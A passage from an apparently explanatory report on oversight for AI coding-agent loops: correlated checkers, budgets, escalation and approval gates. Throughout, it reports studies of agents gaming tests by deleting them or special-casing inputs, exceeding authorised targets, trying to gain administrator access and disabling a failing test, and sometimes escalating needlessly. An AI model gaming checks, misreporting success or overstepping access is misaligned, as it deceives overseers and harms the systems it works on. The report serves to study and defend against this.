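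A loop that returns rejected drafts for another attempt gives each error more chances to get through. If every new version is still wrong and each has an independent 20% chance of passing, the chance that one passes within three attempts is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Real retries should do better, because the checker's comments help the agent find the fault. But when the agent can't repair the fault, repeated attempts amount to a search for a wrong version that the checker will pass.

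### When two checkers share the same blind spots

One response is to add a second checker and accept only drafts that both approve. If each checker misses 20% of wrong drafts and their mistakes are independent, both will miss 4% of wrong drafts (0.2 × 0.2). If the checkers are identical, they miss the same drafts, and 20% of wrong drafts still get through.

Real pairs of checkers fall between making unrelated mistakes and making identical ones. If each checker misses a share *m* of errors, both miss a share *m*² + *φm*(1 − *m*), where *φ* is the correlation between their mistakes, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With *m* at 20% and *φ* at 0.39, both miss about 10%, so adding the second checker halves the errors that get through. If their mistakes were unrelated, it would remove four-fifths of them. The second checker also rejects some good drafts that the first would accept.

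The correlation of 0.39 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli counted a judgement as wrong when it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their mistakes were independent. A standard formula gives the number of effective votes as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Adding more judges of this kind cannot raise that number above about 2.6.

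The panel was right on 72.0% of items, and its best single member on 71.8%. Even when all nine members agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time. These were judgements about language, on items where people often disagree, so the figures may not apply to code. Kohli found a similar lack of independence, though, when models chose the better of two responses.

Designers often try to reduce shared errors by using a checker from another company, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that model judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same provider. A judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer itself. However, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider. *Decision Models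 vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a specialised decision model. The language models repeated nearly all of the decision model's confident errors, and combining the two kinds of judge brought only small gains.

Another problem is self-preference, where a judge scores its own output, or output from its own model family, more highly than it deserves. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that handle images as well as text and found self-preference in all of them, though GPT-4o showed relatively little. But *CAREBench* (2026) found no strong pattern of self-preference when frontier models judged responses to child-safety risks. The bias is hard to identify partly because a model may give its own family high scores when the answers really are better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) traces this confusion through earlier studies. Using a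 different model as the checker is still a sensible precaution, but approvals from two companies' models shouldn't count as independent findings.

The evidence a checker examines may matter more than who made the checker. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes having a separate role from being independent. A second agent with a fresh session is not committed to the first agent's plan, but it may share the same training biases or read the same misleading documentation. It gains independence by collecting its own evidence, for instance by running the tests and trying unusual inputs. In the nightly loop, the second agent should therefore read the failed test and the changed code before it reads the first agent's explanation.

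Nobody can yet quantify the benefit of having a different model write the checks. *Bounded Loops* (2026) calls this its most important open problem and proposes an experiment. One model would plant faults in code, and the researchers would count how many faults the checks miss when the same model writes them and when a different model does.

### Passing the test without doing the task

The wrong drafts so far have been honest mistakes, but an agent can also make a test pass without repairing anything. It can delete the test, change the expected result, or write code that recognises the test's input and returns the expected answer. Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found it in every frontier model tested, most often in Grok 4 and least often in Claude models. Training models to reason by rewarding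 successful attempts (reinforcement learning) raised the rate substantially.

Cheating on automatic checks is hard to measure on ordinary tasks, because an agent that passes may have solved the task. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) uses programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions. A correct solution must fail these tests, so any complete pass is evidence of cheating. Frontier models often cheated, and the stronger ones generally cheated more.

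Newer models don't all follow that trend. According to *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, that model gamed 37.5% of a set of impossible coding problems, compared with 45.0% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI reports a larger improvement on a related fault, in which a model goes beyond its authorised target. This differs from gaming a test, though both can let an agent appear to succeed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page reports that, in a test with difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards went beyond its target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

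An impossible task is an extreme case, so these rates don't predict how often an agent will game an ordinary repair. But repair loops do sometimes receive impossible tasks. Suppose the company changes its refund period from 30 days to 14 and updates the code but not the test. An agent that may not edit the test can then make it pass only by breaking the refund rule or adding a special case for the test.

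Agents also game checks when an honest solution exists. *SpecBench* (2026) reports gaming rates of 78.5% on tasks that ask for faster code for graphics processors and 44.1% on a set of optimisation problems. The models included GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer ones have since replaced. The gap between the score an agent was trying to raise and its real performance grew with the number of steps it could take, so allowing a loop more steps can raise the score without improving the work.

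Past cheating may also lead to more cheating. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), agents played a series of games while remembering the previous ones. Three models found ways to cheat, often only after several games, and once a model had cheated, it was much more likely to do so again. The nightly loop starts each repair with a fresh agent, which removes that memory but not the shared notes.

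### Making a test harder to game

The easiest defence is to forbid gaming in the instructions, though this helps some models more than others. It reduced Claude Mythos Preview's gaming rate on the impossible problems from 37.5% to 20.0%, but Claude Opus 4.6's only from 45.0% to 37.5%. *SpecBench* tested prompts that made agents review their own work. The best versions brought the rate on the graphics-processor tasks down to about 60%, while others didn't help. One version that reduced gaming on those tasks increased it on the optimisation problems from 44.1% to 64.8%.

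Three other defences change what the agent can do or what a pass can prove.

**Tests the agent cannot edit.** The harness can keep the tests in a folder that the agent may read but not change, or restore the original tests before the verifier runs them. Either measure prevents the agent from passing by deleting or rewriting tests, as long as it has no other way to alter the files. The agent can still read the expected answers and write code that returns them.

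**Held-out tests.** The designer can keep some tests hidden from the drafting agent and run them only after it submits, so it can't copy the expected answers. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that some small models learned during training to game a simple number puzzle. When they then solved other programming problems, 5% to 40% of the solutions that passed the visible tests showed signs of exploiting those tests. This figure doesn't show how much of the problem held-out tests would remove from a working loop. The protection weakens over time if the loop reports every hidden failure in detail, because the agent can then adjust its draft to fit the hidden tests. The designer can slow this by adding new tests from time to time and limiting feedback to "passed" or "failed".

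To check that a test detects the fault, the verifier runs it first on the old code, where it must fail, and then on the draft, where it must pass. If the test passes on the old code, the fault may be intermittent or the test may not detect it. Either way, a later pass isn't evidence of a repair. This check is most useful when an agent writes a new test for its own fix, because it exposes tests that could never have failed. Macedo recommends the procedure but doesn't measure its effect. The check can't detect code that special-cases the test's input, so it works best with held-out tests.

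Agents also need an acceptable way to report that they cannot finish a task. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) gives agents tasks with a faulty test and tells them to write "ABORT" and explain why if they cannot complete the work as specified. A repair agent could do the same to report that the refund test is out of date. If the loop accepts only a passing test, an honest agent can only keep trying until the loop stops it.

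### Work with and without a separate verifier

Several controlled comparisons show what a separate verifier adds on single tasks. The largest, *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), compared 17 ways of organising checks across seven coding models. It used 31 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench and a similar selection of real software problems from SWE-bench Verified. In the four designs with independent review, a cheaper model started in a fresh session and ran its own checks. It was not allowed to change the work, and returned its findings to the first agent for repair.

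Independent review raised the share of solved tasks by 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points on Terminal-Bench and by 3.9 to 6.6 on SWE-bench. It raised the total cost by up to a quarter on Terminal-Bench and by up to 4% on SWE-bench. Asking the original agent to recheck its own work gave less consistent results, from a slight loss to a gain of about six points. The designs that simply rejected the agent's claim to have finished cost at least roughly one and a half times as much as using no extra check.

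In one task, the reviewer found a fault that the agent had missed. The agent had translated a program from COBOL, an old business language, into Python, and its own comparisons found no difference. The reviewer tried a subtraction that goes below zero. The Python program wrote a minus sign that the COBOL record has no room for, which broke the required format. The agent reproduced the fault and repaired it.

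Zhang and colleagues also tested adding more reviewers. On Terminal-Bench, the success rate was 62.7% with one reviewer, 64.4% with two and 65.8% with four. Such small gains would be expected if the reviewers miss many of the same errors, although some tasks may have been too hard for the agent to repair. Using a reviewer from the same model family as the agent did not clearly reduce the gains. The reviewer was a Qwen model, and the two Qwen agents gained the most on Terminal-Bench, while Kimi and MiniMax agents gained the most on SWE-bench.

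Kim and colleagues got the opposite result. Across 155 tasks with Gemini-3 Flash in every role, removing the verifier raised the average score by 5.5 points. Elsewhere in the study, this model approved 77% of failing work, so its checks were of little use. The verifier could also only read the files and the executor's logs, whereas Zhang and colleagues' reviewer could run the program. That difference probably explains part of the disagreement, though neither study isolates its effect.

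Their study also supports using permissions to keep the roles separate. When only the prompts assigned the roles, verifiers tried to edit the code 256 times, compared with 72 when the system enforced them. The pass rates were nearly the same, so a team that looked only at results would not have noticed that its verifier had also taken on the maker's role.

A verifier can also hinder good work. In *LoopSkill* (2026), a coding agent alone succeeded on 14 of 20 tasks, an agent with a reviewer on 11 of 19, and an agent under a fuller system of controls on 7 of 19. These numbers are too small to rank the three setups, but on the 18 tasks where the last two could be compared directly, the agent with a reviewer succeeded on four that the fuller system failed, and the fuller system succeeded on none that the agent with a reviewer failed. Verification may help more when false alarms are the main problem.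 *The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes* (2026) found that, for an agent that looks for software flaws, half the reported flaws were genuine with a verification stage, compared with 31% with fixed rules alone.

All these comparisons judge separate tasks. None follows a loop over many nights, so none measures how a wrong acceptance affects later runs. Lulla and colleagues propose a controlled experiment on agent loops, but it too concerns single software problems and doesn't compare a loop with an independent verifier to one without. It varies three things:

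- whether the agent has an explicit goal to resolve the problem
- whether it receives warnings from static analysis, software that inspects code without running it
- whether an automatic rule accepts everything the agent proposes or a model trained on no new data, but guided by records of real developers' decisions, answers its questions

The eight combinations would use the same model, harness and limits. Before the experiment, the researchers would confirm that each problem's tests fail on the original code and pass with a known solution. They would keep the final tests out of the agent's workspace, apply its finished change to a clean copy of the code and run the tests there. They would also count new code warnings and measure computing time and token use. The static analysis condition could show whether an extra level 2 check improves the work, but not how a second agent would affect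 it.

Lulla and colleagues leave that comparison to teams, which could measure how many changes pass the tests and are approved by developers with each kind of checker. For the nightly loop, the team would have to run both versions for several weeks on similar failures. It would also have to keep counting faults after the merge, because those that both the verifier and the reviewer miss appear only when the software is in use.

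## Stopping rules, budgets and calls for human help

When the second agent in the nightly repair loop rejects a draft, the drafting agent has to produce another. If the drafting agent cannot repair the fault, this could continue, adding charges each time, until someone notices the bill. A loop therefore needs rules for when to stop with the task unfinished, and its records have to show whether it finished the task or stopped under those rules.

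### Five ways for a run to end

Macedo distinguishes five terminal states, which are named ways for a loop to end. A single repair in the nightly loop could end in any of them.

| Terminal state | What happened | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Success | The draft passed the tests and the second agent's review | The team reviews the pull request |
| Nothing to do | The failure no longer occurs | The loop records this and takes another failure |
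| Blocked | The agent needs something only a person can supply, such as access to a test database | A person supplies it and the loop tries again |
| Stalled | Several drafts in a row failed in the same way | A person reads the drafts or rewrites the task |
| Out of budget | The run reached its limit on turns or money | A person decides whether the repair is worth more |

A control loop must never count an error or an exhausted budget as success. Suppose an agent repairs failed tests each night and runs out of money with a repair half finished. If the loop records that repair as done, the test drops off the next night's list and nobody looks at it again. This mistake is easy to make because a script that ends without crashing normally reports success. A safer loop starts each run with the status "not finished" and changes it to "success" only after the verifier has recorded a pass.

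Macedo found that 74% of the fifty published designs name their terminal states, though running loops may not keep them apart.

### What each brake fails to notice

A no-progress detector compares successive attempts. TechTalks' *Demystifying loop engineering* recommends ending the loop and alerting an engineer when the files alternate between the same states, the same error keeps returning, or three runs in a row bring no measurable progress. The last test can miss a loop that makes only tiny gains. The article describes autoresearch, a loop by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that edits a model-training program and keeps any change that improves the result. On hard problems, it could spend dozens of cycles adjusting one setting by a fraction of a percent. Requiring a minimum gain would prevent this, but it could also stop an agent that needs several turns to read the code before it edits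 anything.

A turn limit is simpler, since the harness only has to count turns. But it treats all turns alike, and an agent can delete the wrong folder on its second turn. *How are AI agents spending your tokens?* (Smith, 2026) reports that agents' costs come mainly from the text they read. A turn late in a long session can therefore cost far more than an early one. A limit on each run also doesn't stop a loop from starting too many runs.

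A spending cap directly limits what an agent can cost, provided that the cap stops the work. Guildwise HQ (2026) points out in *Provider spend caps as the last brake for an AI agent team* that OpenAI's spending alerts only notify people, while a separate hard limit makes further requests fail. Branden Jenkins, who runs the billing company Maxio, had neither when an agent spent $1,000 over a weekend, as he told Fortune (2026). Churchill (2026) explains in *The token wallet that refilled itself* that Jenkins had set the agent's account to charge his card another $1,000 whenever it ran empty.

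Many caps also react too late. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) reports that common tools add up the cost after each call, when the money has already been spent. A stricter harness estimates the most a call could cost beforehand, then reserves that amount or, if too little remains, refuses the call. Parallel agents can still overspend if two of them read the same balance before either has recorded its spending. In Khan's tests, agents overspent in all 30 trials when they shared a carelessly written counter, but never when the counter handled one update at a time. The estimate can also be too low when a provider bills for hidden reasoning of unpredictable length.

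Even a strict cap limits only the account it applies to. *The Test Suite Was the Incident* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a night when 49 failed test runs used up most of a $200 testing quota at GitHub. A cap on model use would not have counted any of that spending.

A pause control lets a person halt the loop, for instance with a command or a label that the loop checks for before each action. It doesn't detect problems, so it is useful only if somebody is watching or an alert notifies them. Lulla and colleagues found that in 12 of the 217 loops they confirmed, someone had manually switched off every trigger the researchers had detected. Switching off triggers prevents later runs but may not stop the current one. A pause should take effect between actions and save the work so far, since stopping halfway through a database change can do more damage than letting it finish.

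Some loops waste money without triggering any of these limits, because every run ends normally but produces little. Macedo suggests tracking the cost per accepted change, which practitioners rarely measure. If the nightly loop spends $60 and the team accepts 15 changes, each costs $4. If the team accepts only five for the same $60, each costs $12, and someone should investigate the increase.

### How errors build up over a long run

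A long run can fail even when every step is very reliable. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, and errors are independent and never corrected, the chance that 100 steps all succeed is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 95% per step, the chance falls to about 36% after only 20 steps.

A check between steps can catch an error before later work builds on it. Suppose a check catches 80% of faulty stretches of work and never rejects a good one, and the agent redoes each rejected stretch from a clean copy with the same error rate. The chance that an accepted stretch is still faulty is then given by the formula for the share of accepted drafts that are wrong. The chance that the whole run is sound is the product of the chances that each accepted stretch is sound.

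| When the check runs | Chance that the finished work is sound | Average number of steps taken |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 37% | 100 |
| Once, after step 100 | 74% | 203 |
| After every 10 steps | 81% | 108 |
| After every step | 82% | 101 |

A single check at the end doubles the chance of a sound result but also doubles the work, because the agent has to start again about half the time. Checking every ten steps works nearly as well as checking every step, with about a tenth as many checks. A weak check helps much less at any interval. The verifiers that Kim and colleagues tested caught an average of only 51% of faults, and at that rate a check after every step would raise the chance of a sound result to only 61%.

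Real errors are not independent. An agent that misreads the task at step 3 may get the next fifty steps wrong for the same reason, and a checker with the same misreading will pass them all. Agents also correct some of their own mistakes, for example when a command fails. The 37% figure therefore illustrates how errors accumulate but does not predict how any particular loop will perform.

### When a question is worth its cost

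Escalation means that the loop hands a case to a person because a rule or the agent's own uncertainty calls for it. Each question takes up someone's time, so the loop should ask when the answer can be expected to save more than it costs. That is the case when

*p* × *L* × *c* > *k*,

where *p* is the chance of an error that the loop's own checks have not caught, *L* is the loss it would cause, *c* is the chance that the person catches it, and *k* is the cost of asking. Without a question, the expected loss is *pL*. With one, it falls to *p*(1 − *c*)*L*, but the loop's owner also pays *k*.

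Suppose a draft has a 2% chance of containing an uncaught error, a reviewer would catch half of such errors, and interrupting her costs $20. If the error would cost $500, asking her saves 0.02 × $500 × 0.5 = $5 on average, so the loop should continue without her. If the error would cost $10,000, asking saves $100 on average, so the loop should stop and ask. Asking breaks even when the error would cost $2,000. Even with $10,000 at stake, asking isn't worthwhile if she catches fewer than 10% of errors, which may happen when she has to respond to many loops.

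These numbers are hard to obtain. Nobody has seen the uncaught errors yet, and rare errors take large samples to measure. If the true rate is 2%, a team that audits 100 cases has a 13% chance of finding no errors. To measure the catch rate, the team would have to plant known errors among the questions and count how many the reviewer finds. Losses vary widely, since most bad repairs waste an hour of work and a few could stop customers from paying. The $20 also leaves out the delay when a question asked at two in the morning waits until nine.

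If the estimates of *p*, *L* and *c* are each wrong by a factor of two in the same direction, their product is wrong by a factor of eight, which is enough to reverse either decision in the example. The rule is most useful for deciding which kinds of case to ask about first. It counts only losses that someone can price, and designers require approval for some irreversible actions however confident the agent is.

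### Fixed rules and the agent's own uncertainty

A fixed rule might send every draft that touches payment code to a person. The rule applies even when the agent is confidently wrong, and the team can check afterwards that the loop followed it. But it covers only cases the designer foresaw, and it treats a corrected spelling in a payment file like a changed price. An agent that asks when it is unsure can raise a problem nobody listed, such as two project rules that contradict each other, but it has to recognise that it needs help and then ask. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a taxonomy of what goes wrong when people delegate to agents, counts both asking too little and asking too much as failures.

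Agents often keep working after they have enough evidence that they need outside help. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 102 solvable repair tasks and added obstacles to the workspace. Some obstacles required outside help, such as a source folder that the agent had no permission to change. The agents usually had enough evidence of such an obstacle after seven or eight steps, but they made another 39 tool calls on average, and 34.0% of these runs continued to the limit of 80 steps. By comparison, 98.5% of the runs with no obstacle or only a temporary one finished within the limit. One Gemini 3.5 Flash agent tried to gain administrator access and disabled the failing test before reaching the limit.

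The agents could already end a run by reporting that their work was unverified. When the researchers also gave them a tool for escalating to a person, with instructions for using it, the share of blocked runs that reached the limit fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. The share with unsafe requests, such as guessing an administrator's password, fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. A designer can add such a tool without retraining the model.

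The tool did not work for every model. Qwen3-Coder 30B used it in only 19.7% of blocked runs. Chen and colleagues therefore combined the agent's judgement with a fixed rule. When software detected a pattern such as a refused edit followed by a refused change of permissions, it reminded the agent to review what it could still do. In a separate set of tasks, this raised the model's escalation rate from 16.3% to 42.5%. A script removed the obstacle after each accepted request for help, and the share of tasks the model went on to repair rose from 7.6% to 21.8%.

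In ten runs, agents asked for human help too soon, over a temporary fault that more retries would have cleared, and none of those runs produced a working repair. GPT-5.6 Terra was the agent in nine of them. A model judge rated 25.9% of requests for help as missing something the recipient would need, usually an account of what the agent had already changed or tested. The judge was GPT-5.6 Terra, which was also one of the models tested, so the exact share is less certain than the step counts.

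Unlike a locked folder, a vague instruction produces no error message, so the agent may fill the gap without noticing it. *ClarEval* (2026) removes information from programming tasks and measures how many of the necessary questions an agent asks. According to Vaughan's summary (2026), Claude Opus 4.1 asked about 75% of them, and the coding tool Aider with GPT-5 asked 38%. Both models have since had successors. *CONTRA* (2026) tries to filter out needless questions by testing whether the possible answers would lead to programs that behave differently. It improved the choice of questions in four coding agents. The escalation rule supports the same filter, because asking a question cannot prevent a loss if the answer would not change how the program behaves.

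Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the largest body of data from ordinary use, drawn from 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. According to the software company Cosmic, Claude asked questions in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, and people interrupted it in 7.1%. By Claude's own classification, it stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to clarify a vague request in 13%, to ask for missing access in 12% and to ask for approval in 11%.

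These figures measure how often Claude Code asks questions, but not whether it asks at the right times. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The figures also come from sessions in which a person was working with the agent. Nobody can reply during the nightly loop, so when the agent has a question, the loop has to mark that repair as "blocked", save the partial work and move on to the next failure.

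### Runaway loops and their bills

The best-known example of a runaway loop is an anecdote about a $47,000 bill. Some of the four agents researching market data began messaging each other endlessly, and nobody noticed for 11 days. The $47,000 was the total for four weeks, according to ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, though retellings often present it as the cost of those 11 days. RapidFlow Automation's *The $47,000 AI Agent Mistake Nobody Saw Coming* names the engineer Teja Kusireddy as the source of the story, and Anhaia, in *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself*, traces it to a Medium post that the news site Tech Startups picked up in November 2025. The team's company, GetOnStack, now develops infrastructure for such agents, so it has a commercial interest in the story.

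*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes a case with a similar bill, which it attributes to a report by Google Cloud and the security firm Mandiant. A financial company's agent encountered a corrupted value in an accounting ledger and kept trying to correct it. It made more than 15,000 paid calls, at least four a second, and ran up about $50,000 in charges in under an hour, so an hourly budget check could have come too late.

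Another anecdote concerns a loop that checked pull requests every 30 minutes. DevToolPicks' *AI Agents Are Burning Through Bills Overnight* quotes the developer's post, which said that one command had used about $6,000 of Claude overnight. AI Productivity's *One Unattended Claude Loop Cost a Developer $6,000 Overnight* reports that the loop ran 46 times in 26 hours and that a second session left open in the background added to the bill, so the loop's own share is unknown. The least reliable figure in circulation is the claim that a Claude Code loop cost $16,000 to $50,000 in five hours in July 2025. freeCodeCamp repeats it, but its origin is unclear and the range is too wide to be a measurement.

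An agent can run up a large bill without getting stuck in a loop. In May 2026 an agent rented five large servers to scan DN42, a hobbyists' computer network, and its operator received a bill for $6,531 after one day, which Amazon later reduced to $1,894. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) bases its account on a write-up by the network operator Lan Tian and the agent operator's own statements, which outsiders cannot check. A turn limit would not have capped this bill, because rented servers cost money even when the agent is idle. An alert might also have come late, since Amazon updates its budget figures at most three times a day.

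Khan offers firmer evidence that the problem recurs. He collected 63 confirmed overruns from 21 agent frameworks between 2023 and 2026, each with a quoted GitHub issue and a statement from a user or maintainer. Two people classified the reports independently and largely agreed. Because Khan searched for overruns and his collection excludes closed commercial platforms, it doesn't show how often loops overrun.

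## Human approval before consequential actions

A spending cap limits what a loop can cost, but an agent can delete a customer database for a few cents. The designer can add an approval gate for such actions, so that the loop stops and waits for a person to approve. The gate applies every time, not only when the agent is uncertain enough to ask. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) classifies the ways people control agents and finds that an approval gate is the only one that pauses the agent and leaves a decision to a human.

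The person may be approving a single command, a set of edits, a plan for a whole task or a request for wider permissions. Some approval gates accept only a yes or no, while others let the person add comments or changes.

### Which actions need a gate

Like any other question to a person, an approval gate is worth the interruption when a mistake would be serious and hard to undo. Deleting data that has no backup clearly needs a gate, and so does sending an email or publishing code, since nobody can take back what an outsider has already read. Payments and changes to production usually need one too. In the nightly repair loop, an agent can draft a fix without approval because the team can throw the draft away, but only a person can merge it.

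Developers seem to want approval gates in similar places. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. Of these, 65% wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous.

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing that decides whether an action needs human approval mainly by where the action takes effect. Agents can read logs and documentation and edit files in the user's project folders without approval. They need approval to write anywhere else in the user's home folder or to submit a scientific workflow to run. The home folder rule keeps the agent from changing its own permission settings without approval.

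### An approval for one exact version

Suppose a team member approves a repair, and an agent then changes two more lines in response to a comment. The pull request has the same number and title, but nobody has approved the code it now contains. If the loop records that the pull request was approved but not which version, it will merge the new lines as well.

The loops at MewDesign avoid this by tying each approval to one version of the code. Every saved version has an identifier computed from its contents, so any edit produces a new identifier. Pang and colleagues treat an approval as a receipt with seven fields. A receipt in the nightly loop could look like this.

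| Field | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Who gave the approval | A team member on the list of approvers |
| Action | What the loop may do | Merge |
| Target | The work item and the environment | Pull request 214, main code |
| Version | The exact version approved | The version with identifier 7f3a9c |
| Scope | How far the permission extends | This merge, but no release to customers |
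| Time issued | When the person gave it | 9:04 on Tuesday |
| Consumed | Whether the loop has already used it | No |

Before it acts, the loop reads the current state of the project again and checks the receipt against it. If *r* is the receipt, *G* the current state and *H*(*G*) the identifier of the current version, then

*r* is valid ⇔ trusted(actor) ∧ target = target(*G*) ∧ version = *H*(*G*) ∧ allowed(action, scope) ∧ not consumed ∧ fresh(*r*, *G*).

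All six conditions must hold:

- The actor is on the list of approvers.
- The target is the work item and environment that the loop is about to change.
- The version is the current one.
- The action falls within the scope.
- The loop has not used the receipt before, so one approval cannot authorise the same action twice.
- The receipt has not expired, and nothing else has happened that would cancel it.

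When the agent changes its two lines, *H*(*G*) changes and the receipt becomes invalid, whether or not the edit was important. An approval also covers only one environment, so permission to release a version to the test system doesn't allow the loop to release it to customers.

Test results follow the same rule. Each piece of evidence names the claim it supports, the version tested, the verifier and the result. The loop may treat a task as finished only if

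for every required claim *q*, there is a record *e* with *e*.claim = *q*, *e*.version = *H*(*G*) and *e*.result = pass.

A test that passed at 9:00 is not evidence about the code as it stands at 9:30. One kind of evidence also can't replace another. A successful build shows that the software can be assembled but not that it is running, and a healthy server may still be running the old version.

A new version can still arrive between the check and the merge, as Pang and colleagues acknowledge. A merge command that fails if the version has changed would close this gap. The check on the actor also fails if the GitHub account that MewDesign's automation shares with a person can give approvals, because the person's approval then looks the same as one an agent wrote. The scheme is also so strict that correcting a spelling mistake in a comment voids the approval, and each repeated request gives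 the approver another reason to stop reading closely.

### Five test locks at MewDesign

People at MewDesign approve plans, control production and approve each version before it goes to the test system. The company's audit covered 50 records from 26 work items, dated 20 to 22 July 2026. The records consisted of 14 plans, 17 claims on tasks, seven reviews, seven reports of test evidence and five test locks. A test lock marks the exact version that a loop proposes to release for testing.

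Three of the five locked changes went on to the test system, where the loop confirmed each time that the right version was running. The other two stopped before the merge. Pang and colleagues don't offer this as a success rate, since the tasks differed and had not been sampled for an experiment. The two stopped changes do show that reaching the lock did not guarantee a release.

For one released change, a loop published the plan at 5:17. Someone replied at 5:59 with the approval phrase but added other text, so the loop did not accept it. A reply containing only the phrase came at 8:03. Another loop recorded its review at 11:40, the lock followed at 12:42, and a person approved that version at 13:52. By 14:16 the loop had found the intended version running, with no restarts, and two end-to-end tests had passed. The process took 8 hours and 59 minutes. The loops spent nearly four of those hours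 waiting for an acceptable approval, including two hours after the wrongly worded reply.

At 14:59 another review produced a new version of the change. The lock, approval and test evidence no longer counted because they belonged to the old version. The loops set up a replacement path to the test system at 15:01. When the reviewing loop inspected it at 15:56, the automatic checks still referred to an earlier state of the code, so the loop stopped instead of relying on them.

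The audit contains only one such episode, so it can't show how reliably the loops would reject an outdated approval. All the authors work for MewDesign, whose main designer audited his own system without a comparison group. The audit also didn't measure how much time or attention the approvers spent, which matters a lot because a receipt can prove that someone approved version 7f3a9c but not that they read it.

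### How closely people read approval prompts

Coding agents have traditionally asked for approval much more often than MewDesign's loops do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. A high approval rate alone doesn't show whether people reject the dangerous requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them dangerous, and a person rejects 30. The approval rate is 97% whether those 30 include all ten dangerous requests or none of them.

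Planting a dangerous request is a better way to measure whether people catch one. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent in a test environment, and in each session replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command that would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

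The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what for, and they had less reason to be careful than developers working on their own code. Anthropic also used the result to justify a change to its product. The decline within sessions is still good evidence of fatigue, but fatigue can't be the whole explanation, since even testers who had seen few prompts missed about 83% of the dangerous commands.

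Some approval prompts are also nearly impossible to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) cites `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. User review contributed to the problem in 105 of the paper's 290 reports. Users had let agents act without asking in 80 of these, and the prompt had told them too little in 31, with some overlap. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have skipped permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks switched off.

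Wu and colleagues found little sign that developers who review code carefully are also careful with approval prompts. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy tended to look less closely at the prompts that remained. Knowing about a past security or privacy problem didn't seem to help, since 70% of those who knew of one often approved without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't.

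One encouraging exception was that developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line record of an agent's changes, were less likely to approve destructive commands, changes to production settings and access to sensitive files or data without checking them. These habits were self-reported, and the association can't show that reading diffs makes anyone more careful. Careful people may be more likely to read diffs.

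### Approving a plan

A plan lets a person make one decision about a whole task. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that they give plans more thought. But they may also reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people can tell a good plan from a bad one. Its 248 participants worked on six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight, with a simulated assistant that wrote a plan and then carried it out. Three of the six plans had faults. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each step as the assistant carried it out, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

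Among participants who couldn't edit the plans, between 79% and 97% trusted the faulty ones, depending on the task and the group. Being able to edit did not make people's trust more accurate. It helped with a plan that combined two currency trades into one step, which caused the assistant to miss one. With editing, 10% to 13% of participants completed that task, compared with none without it. But on average, participants' edits made all three of the correct plans worse.

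Approving individual steps made the most difference when the task was to book a trip to Japan. The plan was correct, but the assistant often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Without step-by-step approval, 3% to 6% of participants got a correct result, compared with 22% to 23% with it. Approving a plan doesn't catch mistakes the agent makes later, while carrying it out. The assistant used GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than today's, so current agents probably write fewer faulty plans, but it is unclear whether people would notice the faults that remain.

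### Fewer prompts and better timing

The usual remedy for approval fatigue is to ask less often, in the hope that people will take each question more seriously. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary and 7 went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

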